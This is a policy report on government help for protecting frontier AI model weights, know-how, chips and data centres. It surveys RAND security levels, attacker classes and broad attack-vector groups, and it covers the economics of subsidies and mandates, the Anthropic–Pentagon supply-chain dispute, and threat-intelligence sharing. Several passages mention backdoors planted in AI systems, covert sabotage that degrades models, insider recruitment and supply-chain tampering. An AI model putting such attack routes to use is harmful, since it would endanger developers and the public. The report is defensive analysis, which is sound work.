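# How governments can help protect AI chips, data centres and staff from theft and sabotage

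## What needs protecting, from whom, and what a government can add

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and produces a file of numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal that file, the know-how behind it and the chips, and in a crisis they might prefer sabotage. Like other companies, developers do most of the work of protecting themselves, but some defences need powers or information that only a state has.

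### Four assets, and three kinds of harm

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary that later work uses. It focused on weights because they are the product of everything a developer spends on training, and it cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a security team has some hope of noticing someone transferring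 a full copy.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, and their size does not protect them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also a RAND report, that a valuable method may fit into a few sentences of conversation. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. They are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

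An accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor. Accelerators are worth stealing because they are expensive and scarce, and worth tampering with because they hold a model's weights in memory while it runs. The data centre is the building that houses them, including its electricity supply, cooling and network connections. An attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to stop the work by damaging the data centre.

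Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, separates theft from malicious modification and from sabotage. The distinction matters because a defence against one may be useless against another. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a building slows a thief but does not protect against an altered chip or a fire. A thief who copies data leaves the original behind, so the owner may never learn of the theft. A secretly modified asset still appears to work. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden way in, in an AI system in peacetime for use in war. Destruction is usually obvious, but sabotage can also be covert. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, warns of interference that is very hard to detect and at first may only make a model underperform and use up the developer's resources.

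### From chip design to AI developer

An accelerator passes through many companies before a developer uses it, and the company holding it is usually responsible for its security. Each company protects its own premises and relies on contracts and inspection for the security of what the previous company supplies.

| Step | Typical companies | Who is responsible for security |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | The designer, for the blueprints and the chip's built-in software (firmware) |
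| Fabrication | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan | The manufacturer, for its customers' designs and its own production line |
| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | TSMC and specialist contractors, with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | The packaging company; the memory makers answer for their own parts |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | The assembler, including for boards, power supplies and network parts from smaller suppliers |
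| Transport | Freight companies | The carrier, on terms that the seller or buyer sets |
| Data centre | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | The operator, for guards, entry, maintenance and disposal |
| Use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The developer, for its software, user accounts, staff and weights |

Google handles several steps in the chain, designing chips, running data centres and training models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, so people they do not employ can physically reach machines that hold their model weights. No company is responsible for the whole chain. Nevo wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, to map the route components take from manufacture to deployment and look for points in shipping and handling where someone could tamper with them. He proposes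 this as new work, which suggests that no such map existed when he wrote.

Chips from a supplier may arrive counterfeit or altered, which is a failure of supply chain integrity. They may also not arrive at all, because an adversary controls the supplier or can cut it off. This second problem is supply dependence, and inspecting delivered chips does not solve it.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

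RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class. The people, time and money in the second column below define each class, and the names are only illustrations.

| Class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
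| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies; routine operations by the leading cyber powers | SL4 |
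| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the money and ten times the people of an OC4 operation. OC5 operations are also rarer. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. The assurance that the security levels offer is weaker towards the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas someone "could plausibly" make that claim about an SL5 system for most OC5 operations.

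An insider is someone with authorised access who steals, leaks or sabotages, whether willingly, under pressure or because they have been deceived. RAND places insiders in OC3, and SL2 does not account for them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. That placement fits an employee acting alone. But an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has its money, training and patience behind them. They belong in OC4 or OC5, since RAND counts human intelligence gathering among the skills of those categories.

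Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL3 adds an insider threat programme, sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, and a requirement that suppliers' security match the developer's own, which RAND extends even to suppliers of air conditioners. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees and the vetting of investors. At SL5, everyone who enters the room containing the weights is supervised, hardware comes only from the developer or an extremely reliable source, and senior staff have personal protection. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A cross-industry task force, which Thiergart co-leads, has since set out to make it attainable.

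The scale has limits that matter for policy. It covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage. The insights report extends it to know-how, with separate benchmarks, and accepts that a developer might reasonably protect weights at one level and know-how at another. The scale is also based on interviews with about 30 experts rather than on tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

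### Ways in

RAND identified 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights) and sorted them into nine groups. Five groups mainly involve software: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, and exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. A sixth covers harder routes to data, such as wiretapping and picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

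The other three groups contain 15 of the 38 vectors and concern premises, suppliers and people. Seven involve physical access, ranging from a small device left in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three are supply chain attacks, which come through equipment and services, outside code, or vendors who hold sensitive information. Five involve human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting an attacker's candidate hired. Spending more on software security does not make up for a weakness in any of these areas.

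RAND's experts largely agreed about digital attack vectors, but their answers varied widely on physical, supplier and human ones, and on what the most capable attackers can do. The evidence is therefore thinnest in the areas where governments have most to offer and officials most need it. The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they considered a significant source of risk. Participants in the May 2025 workshop behind the insights report put human intelligence at the top of their list of threats.

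### Where developers stand now

Companies mostly publish plans. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some into law. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale and recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated commentary, DeepMind says it has put SL2 in place. OpenAI's framework promises extra security during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company releases it, but gives little detail about the measures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals, but the company blacks out parts of it, in part to avoid telling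 attackers about its current protections. That is a fair reason, but it means nobody outside the company can check what those parts say.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate how secure developers are. In May 2025 Thiergart put most leading developers between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some much lower, and said that this was her own assessment. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4-type measures, namely allowing only approved programs to run on certain systems and limiting how much data can leave the network, though SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit. Together, the two estimates suggest some improvement over a year, but neither is based on an audit.

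Recent lapses make the SL3 estimate look generous, at least for Anthropic. The same essay lists three from the spring of 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model early, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, and in April a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None was a theft of weights, but the third came through a supplier, and under SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the developer. Even if the estimate is right, SL3 describes protection against criminals and lone insiders, not against routine operations by intelligence agencies, which are one class higher.

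### What a state has that a company lacks

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts for *AI Security Priorities* and concluded that hostile states pose threats that no single company can handle. This conclusion calls for some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. Nevo is an author of this paper, both RAND reports and the *Sprint* essay, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

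A state has some resources that a private company cannot get, and secret intelligence is the clearest example. An agency may learn from an intercepted message or a source abroad that a foreign service has chosen a particular developer as a target. The developer, watching its own network, would see only the attack, and might miss even that. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out that American agencies can already pass on such warnings. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share, however, because it would reveal how the agency got it.

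Governments also keep records that commercial background checks do not cover, such as immigration files and what counterintelligence services (the agencies that find and stop foreign spying) know about a person's contacts. If an employee steals something, the company can dismiss and sue him, but searching his home, seizing his devices and arresting him at the airport are jobs for the police.

Governments can also use force. A developer can hire armed guards, but nobody expects a private company to repel the military takeover on RAND's list. Customs officers can open shipments at the border, and a government can ban a supplier's products outright. Finally, a government can buy on a large enough scale to create things no single developer would order. Nevo suggests reserves of critical AI components, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and government-owned data centres built to SL5,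 at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

### Forms that help can take

A government can use any of these powers to help a company in several ways, which proposals often fail to distinguish. The lightest is advice, such as published guidance on controlling access to weights, which companies are free to ignore. Officials can also do the work themselves as a service, for example by giving threat briefings or lending a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA lead red-team exercises every quarter. Governments can also provide money, including research grants, purchase contracts and subsidies.

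A government can remove legal obstacles by granting permission. One such permission is a security clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information. Without it, an agency cannot brief a company's security chief on the most useful material. Another is an exemption from employment law, which Nevo thinks developers may need to screen staff more closely, citing the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Different forms of government help can be combined. In staff screening, for example, a government could advise on what to check, run the checks, pay for them, permit questions that the law otherwise forbids, or require the whole procedure. Each choice leaves the company with a different amount of discretion.

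A legal duty is the heaviest form of government involvement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework. Publishing a plan is a much smaller obligation than keeping out a specified class of attacker, and the nearest models for that kind of duty are in other industries. A separate RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors found four elements critical to getting companies to comply: an institution with the capacity to lead, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and means of enforcement.

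## Deciding what help to give and who should pay

Officials deciding how to help AI developers have to separate the protections a company will buy anyway from those it would buy if somebody shared the cost and those it will buy only if the law requires them. Which group a protection falls into depends mostly on who loses money when a theft succeeds, and how much.

### Why companies buy too little security

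Developers already have strong reasons to guard their models, which are their main product. Nevo accepts this in his proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, but argues that they will still spend less than the country needs, because a company would bear only a fraction of the possible harm. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The wartime backdoor he describes is an example, since it may not affect the developer's profits at all in peacetime.

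Competition also discourages developers from investing in security. A developer that spends heavily on it while its rivals do not has less money for research, and its engineers work under restrictions that the rivals' engineers don't face. Ladish (2024), who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that reaching SL5 would take about a third of a developer's budget, though he stressed that the figure was rough. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3 and perhaps a few of them to SL4. Paying developers can make up for an externality, but it does less to ease their fear of falling behind, which goes away only if their rivals have to take the same measures.

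Better security will also take time to develop. Nevo writes that the United States would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on it tomorrow. Ladish cites a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research could take up to five years. A company planning its next model has little reason to start work that might only become useful in five years, or might turn out to be unnecessary. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool and get approval before installing it on an important system.

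Nevo calls his solution optionality. The government would pay now to develop strong protections, including pilot versions of secure facilities, but leave open whether anyone has to use them. If a model later proved dangerous or strategically important, an agency or the developer could put the protections in place quickly. Their use could be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory, depending on the need. Nevo argues that this preparation does not in itself slow AI research.

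That seems right for the preparation, and it makes the proposal much easier to accept. But an option is only useful if somebody exercises it in time, and moving a model to a more secure data centre does nothing about copies of the weights that a thief has already made. The government would therefore need a way to recognise a strategically important model early, preferably before training ends, and Nevo says little about who would make that judgement.

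According to Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, developers and their lobbyists, policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives think that companies' own incentives are enough. They argue that companies want to avoid both technical catastrophe and Chinese dominance, and that export controls slow China down in the meantime. Arnold replies that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, and that prosecutions come only after the spy has got in. This is a good reply about what companies are able to do, but it leaves open how much they are willing to spend, which some arithmetic can help estimate.

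### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A security measure costs a developer $400 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 6% to 3%. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $40 billion.

The expected yearly loss is the chance of theft multiplied by the cost of a theft. The measure lowers the company's expected loss from $300 million to $150 million. The company declines it because it would pay $400 million to save $150 million. Society's expected loss falls from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion, a net gain of $800 million after subtracting the measure's $400 million cost.

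The company's decision makes financial sense, because even a measure that made theft impossible would save it only $300 million a year, which is less than the price. Telling its board about the threat, or asking the company to take security more seriously, would not change its decision. The state has to change what the company pays, earns or is allowed to do.

| Instrument | When the company adopts the measure | Company's yearly gain or loss | Cost to the public |
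|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $0 | An expected $800 million a year in lost net benefit |
| Subsidy | When the subsidy reaches $250 million | $0 at that level; a gain of $150 million if the state pays the full price | The subsidy |
| Contract condition | When the contract brings in at least $250 million a year in profit | Contract profit minus $250 million | Any rise in the contract price |
| Legal duty on all developers | Always, if the state enforces it | A loss of $250 million | Inspection and enforcement |

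A subsidy only has to fill the gap of $250 million, and anything above that is a gift to the company. The state will have trouble finding the right figure, because the company knows its own costs better and has an incentive to exaggerate the gap. A subsidy for a measure that costs less than $150 million buys no extra protection, since the company would have paid for it anyway.

A contract condition means the government buys AI services only from companies that adopt the measure. This uses money the government would spend anyway and requires no new security law. But a company that sells little to the government can give up those sales, and one that stays may raise its prices to cover the cost.

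Under a legal duty, the company and its customers pay. Whether that is fairer than a subsidy is a political judgement, but a duty has a practical advantage when companies compete. Suppose the measure also slows research, so that the company loses another $300 million a year in profit to its rivals. The subsidy would now have to be $550 million. If the rivals had to adopt the same measure, most of that extra loss would disappear, because no company would gain customers from another. Some of it may remain, because the duty doesn't cover foreign rivals. But if the prescribed measure turns out not to work, every company has to keep paying for it until lawmakers change the rule.

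Real officials will not have figures like these. Nobody knows the yearly chance of theft at a developer, and Ladish points out that victims never detect most attacks by states. Officials can still calculate what would have to be true for a measure to justify its cost. If a theft would cost society $40 billion, a $400 million measure is worth having as long as it cuts the chance of theft by at least one percentage point. If the measure cuts the chance by three points, it is worth having as long as a theft would cost society more than about $13 billion. Experts who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether a measure meets a threshold like these.

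### Objections about money, effort, secrecy and speed

Taxpayers may wonder why they should pay for security at some of the best-funded companies in the world. In the example, the company's wealth doesn't affect its decision, because a rich company has no more reason than a poor one to spend $400 million to save $150 million. But wealth does affect which policy makes sense, because if developers can afford a measure, the government can get the same protection without public money by legally requiring it. The case for public money is stronger where many companies would benefit and none would pay alone, as with research into tamper-resistant hardware, or where the public keeps what it buys, as with the government-owned facilities in Nevo's plan. Arnold describes security spending as a "strategic co-investment" by the government that would also strengthen the developers financially, which may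 appeal to companies but gives taxpayers more reason to object.

Free protection can also lead a company to spend less on its own. Suppose the same invented company, with a 6% yearly chance of theft, can halve that chance with a measure costing $100 million. The measure reduces its expected loss by $150 million, so the company buys it and the chance falls to 3%. If the state then provides a different protection for free that also halves the chance, the company's own measure cuts the chance only from 3% to 1.5%. That saves $75 million, which is less than the measure costs, so the company drops it. The chance of theft is still 3%, but the state now pays for the protection instead of the company.

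To prevent this, the state can make its help conditional on the company keeping up its own defences, and check that it does. Some kinds of help carry less of this risk. For example, a warning about a particular attacker makes the company's own monitoring more useful, so the company has more reason to pay for monitoring.

Governments are also not especially good at keeping secrets. Ladish recounts how China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving on from there. In another case, Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the database of people who had applied for security clearances. The application form asks about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, all of which would be useful for blackmail. Ladish uses these cases to show what a determined state can steal even from an owner with every reason to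 resist, and they are hardly an argument for leaving companies to manage alone. But they do matter when deciding what form help should take. An agency would create a very attractive target for spies if it gathered the personal files of every leading AI researcher in one database, whereas sending its specialists to a developer adds no new target.

The objection that security slows research is harder to answer, because it is partly true. Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between speed and security. Optionality postpones the slowdown until somebody decides that a model needs the protection. A government can limit the harm to research by applying strict rules to only a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would base duties on the amount of computing power used in training, so that they fall only on the handful of companies able to pay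 for the largest training runs. He expects compliance to cost those companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. Ladish's guess of a third of the budget is higher, but he was talking about SL5 and Belfield about a wider set of rules. The months a developer gains by skipping security are also worth much less if a rival state can steal the result.

### Leverage over companies: the Anthropic dispute

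When a company depends on the state for clearances, contracts or secure buildings, officials can take them away. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, showed how far a government might go in a dispute with a developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts in detail, and most of them are undisputed.

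American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the department could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

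On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. According to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute, Hegseth did not suggest that the models were insecure.

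Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became hostile in the press. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

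The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged their use in two courts. In California the company won on most of its claims. The law at issue there covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and in August the judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing it was entitled to. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but that the evidence did not support the wider penalties. The law required officials to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record showed that they had.

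Anthropic lost in Washington under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided on 25 September that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whether or not the supplier means any harm, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

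The government had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over which lawful uses to allow. Commanders do want to know in advance whether a tool will work, but the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help with the changeover. The government also weakened its own case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that it abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

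The second designation still applies to Pentagon work but does not bar Anthropic from work for the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

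The dispute began with a sales contract and did not involve security help, and a company could accept warnings about spies without selling anything to the military. But the dispute spread to two departments that Nevo's plan relies on to help protect developers. Within days of the president's order, the Department of Homeland Security moved to block its staff from using Anthropic's tools, and the nuclear security arm of the Department of Energy issued stop-work orders to the company. A security chief would find it difficult to share her company's worst vulnerabilities with an agency under orders to cut ties with it.

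The size of the penalty a government threatens also matters. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so a security condition in that contract alone would not have covered the $250 million gap in the invented example. Exclusion from business with every defence contractor is a far heavier penalty. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A government that can threaten losses that large could get companies to adopt almost any security measure, but it could also use the threat to get things unrelated to security.

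A state that wants companies to trust its help can limit its own discretion. It can list in law the grounds on which an agency may withdraw a clearance or service, require notice and a hearing first, and give the protective work to an agency that does not also buy the company's products. These safeguards would help, but the Washington ruling shows that their strength depends heavily on how the law is worded. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions interfere with government plans.

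### Voluntary commitments and binding duties

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the order's main mechanism is a voluntary review of new models before release.

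The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it along with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
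- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement.

At a later meeting with the administration, the companies agreed on dates. Reuters reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

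None of this addresses espionage. The four commitments concern what a model might do. They list "cybersecurity" as a dangerous ability of the model and don't mention the company's own defences. Neither the commitments nor the milestones mention stolen weights, spies, insiders or altered chips. A company could meet every deadline and still have weights that a bribed employee could steal. The structure might be useful later, since an auditor who already visits to check one set of controls could also check security controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

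The accord also leaves out companies that matter for physical security. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon run many of the data centres that store other companies' models. The same article notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although its text leaves open the possibility of making its commitments law.

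The European Union's AI Act obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. One way for companies to show that they comply is to sign a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to withstand. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This addresses theft and sabotage more directly than anything in the White House accord, but each company still judges whether a foreign intelligence service belongs on its list, and companies have an obvious interest in leaving it off.

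Belfield suggests moving from one approach to the other in stages. Companies would first tell the government what physical and digital protections they have. As models became more capable, the state would turn these reports into fixed requirements and tighten them. At SL4 and SL5, companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies. To make companies take part, governments could let only those that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would put more pressure on developers than a contract condition, because they can do without government customers but cannot train a leading model without chips. The Anthropic dispute also gives companies reason to fear this kind of pressure. Arnold would instead sort models into tiers by risk. Low-risk models would not be regulated, while the most dangerous would require government-audited data centres and federal vetting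 of staff.

Governments can choose different routes for different protections. If a measure saves a company more than it costs, published guidance should be enough, and spending public money on the measure would be wasteful. If a measure is already on the market but costs a company more than it saves, it is a good candidate for a legal duty on all large developers, with time to comply and someone to check that they have. A duty makes little sense for protections that nobody has developed yet, which in 2024 included much of SL5, so the state has to pay for research first. Where only the state can do the work, as with secret intelligence about an attacker's plans, it will have to pay for that work and decide how much a company must do in return.

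## Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies

Intelligence about an attacker's plans helps a company only if it reaches someone who is allowed to hear it and has the authority to act on it. Governments have passed warnings to banks, power companies and defence contractors for decades, so most of the procedures already exist. They are harder to use with AI developers, because many of their staff hold no security clearance and no American agency is specifically responsible for protecting them.

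### From discovery to response

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency learns from a source abroad that a foreign intelligence service wants to recruit maintenance staff at a data centre where an AI developer rents computing capacity.

The agency first decides whom to warn. Warning only the developer would achieve little, because the data centre's operator employs the staff and controls access to the building. Other developers renting space there may also need the warning. Each extra recipient makes it more likely that the foreign intelligence service will find out what the agency knows and look for the source. The agency that collected the intelligence normally controls its release, so any other agency must ask permission before passing it on, which takes time.

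The agency can then declassify the warning by writing a version that leaves out how it got the information, which officials call a tear line. Anyone may read this version, but it might say only that foreign services are approaching maintenance staff at data centres, without naming the building. Alternatively, the agency can brief cleared staff and name the building. Often it is best to do both, telling the security chief everything and giving her an unclassified text for the people who will carry out the protective work, most of whom have no clearance. She also needs to know which steps she may order and what reason she may give for them.

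The company and the operator respond, perhaps by having technicians work in pairs and asking staff to report unusual approaches. Two technicians then say that a recruiter has offered them generous pay for details about the site. The company tells the agency, which now knows that its source was right and what cover the foreign service is using, and can warn other companies. The report may also lead to a criminal investigation. If the company doesn't report back, the agency cannot tell whether its source is reliable.

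### What a company needs before it can hear secrets

To receive classified threat intelligence, an AI company first needs staff with security clearances. Even someone with a clearance may see a particular item only if she needs it for her work. A company cannot clear its own staff, and in the United States it needs a government sponsor to start the process. It should have at least two cleared people, in case one is away, and one of them should have the authority to order a system shut down without first explaining why to an uncleared boss. The checks can take months. Anthropic's facility clearance, which allows a company as a whole to do classified work, took 18 months, so developers need to apply before a threat arises.

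The company also needs an approved room if it wants to discuss or store classified material on its own premises. For the most sensitive intelligence, the room must be built to keep out listening devices, and nobody may bring a phone into it. A company without an approved room can send its cleared staff to a government building. This is much cheaper, but staff cannot take classified notes back to the office, and the journey would delay them in an emergency.

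Finally, the government and the company each need a named contact and a deputy who can be reached at any hour. This costs almost nothing, but it is harder than it sounds for the company, because several agencies might have intelligence to share with it.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting foreign communications | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ |
| Running human sources abroad | CIA | Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) |
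| Countering foreign spies at home | FBI | MI5 |
| Advising companies on cyber defence | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the NSA for defence contractors | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| Advising on buildings and staff | CISA on buildings; the FBI on approaches by foreign services | National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5 |
| Technical expertise on AI models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | AI Security Institute |

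Britain has an advantage in sharing warnings because its National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies, is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. A warning can therefore go from the staff who collect intelligence to those who advise companies within one organisation. In the United States, the same warning may have to pass from the NSA, part of the Pentagon, to CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA has its own AI Security Center, but a developer still needs to know which agency to call first.

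### Four channels compared

Direct briefings suit specific warnings meant for a few people. Governments can also set up an information-sharing centre for the industry, require companies to report incidents, or designate AI as critical infrastructure, the official category for systems a country cannot do without. In the United States, the law on incident reporting is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

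| Channel | What it provides | What it costs | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Specific warnings about a target, an attacker or a method | Clearances, an approved room, officials' time and some risk to sources | Possible now for cleared staff, but companies have no general right to one |
| AI information-sharing centre | Quick exchange of technical warnings among companies | Analysts, fees and some trust between competitors | US: a 2025 policy proposal, voluntary for companies; the main protections for sharing depend on repeated extensions by Congress |
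| Mandatory incident reports | A view of attacks across many companies, including embarrassing ones | Staff time in the middle of a crisis, and analysts to read the reports | US: Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its duties start only when the final rule takes effect |
| Critical-infrastructure designation | A lead agency, a place in national risk planning and regular contact with officials | Political effort, disputes between agencies and possibly new duties | US: AI is not a designated sector. UK: data centres have had the status since September 2024 |

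### An information-sharing centre for AI

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. When one member suffers an attack, it sends the technical details to the centre, whose analysts remove the victim's name and warn the others. Members usually mark each item with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share it.

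The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. This centre would help a hospital worried about its AI software at least as much as a developer guarding model weights. There is little public sign that it has opened. *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces the October 2025 opening in Florida of a separate body that is also called AI-ISAC.

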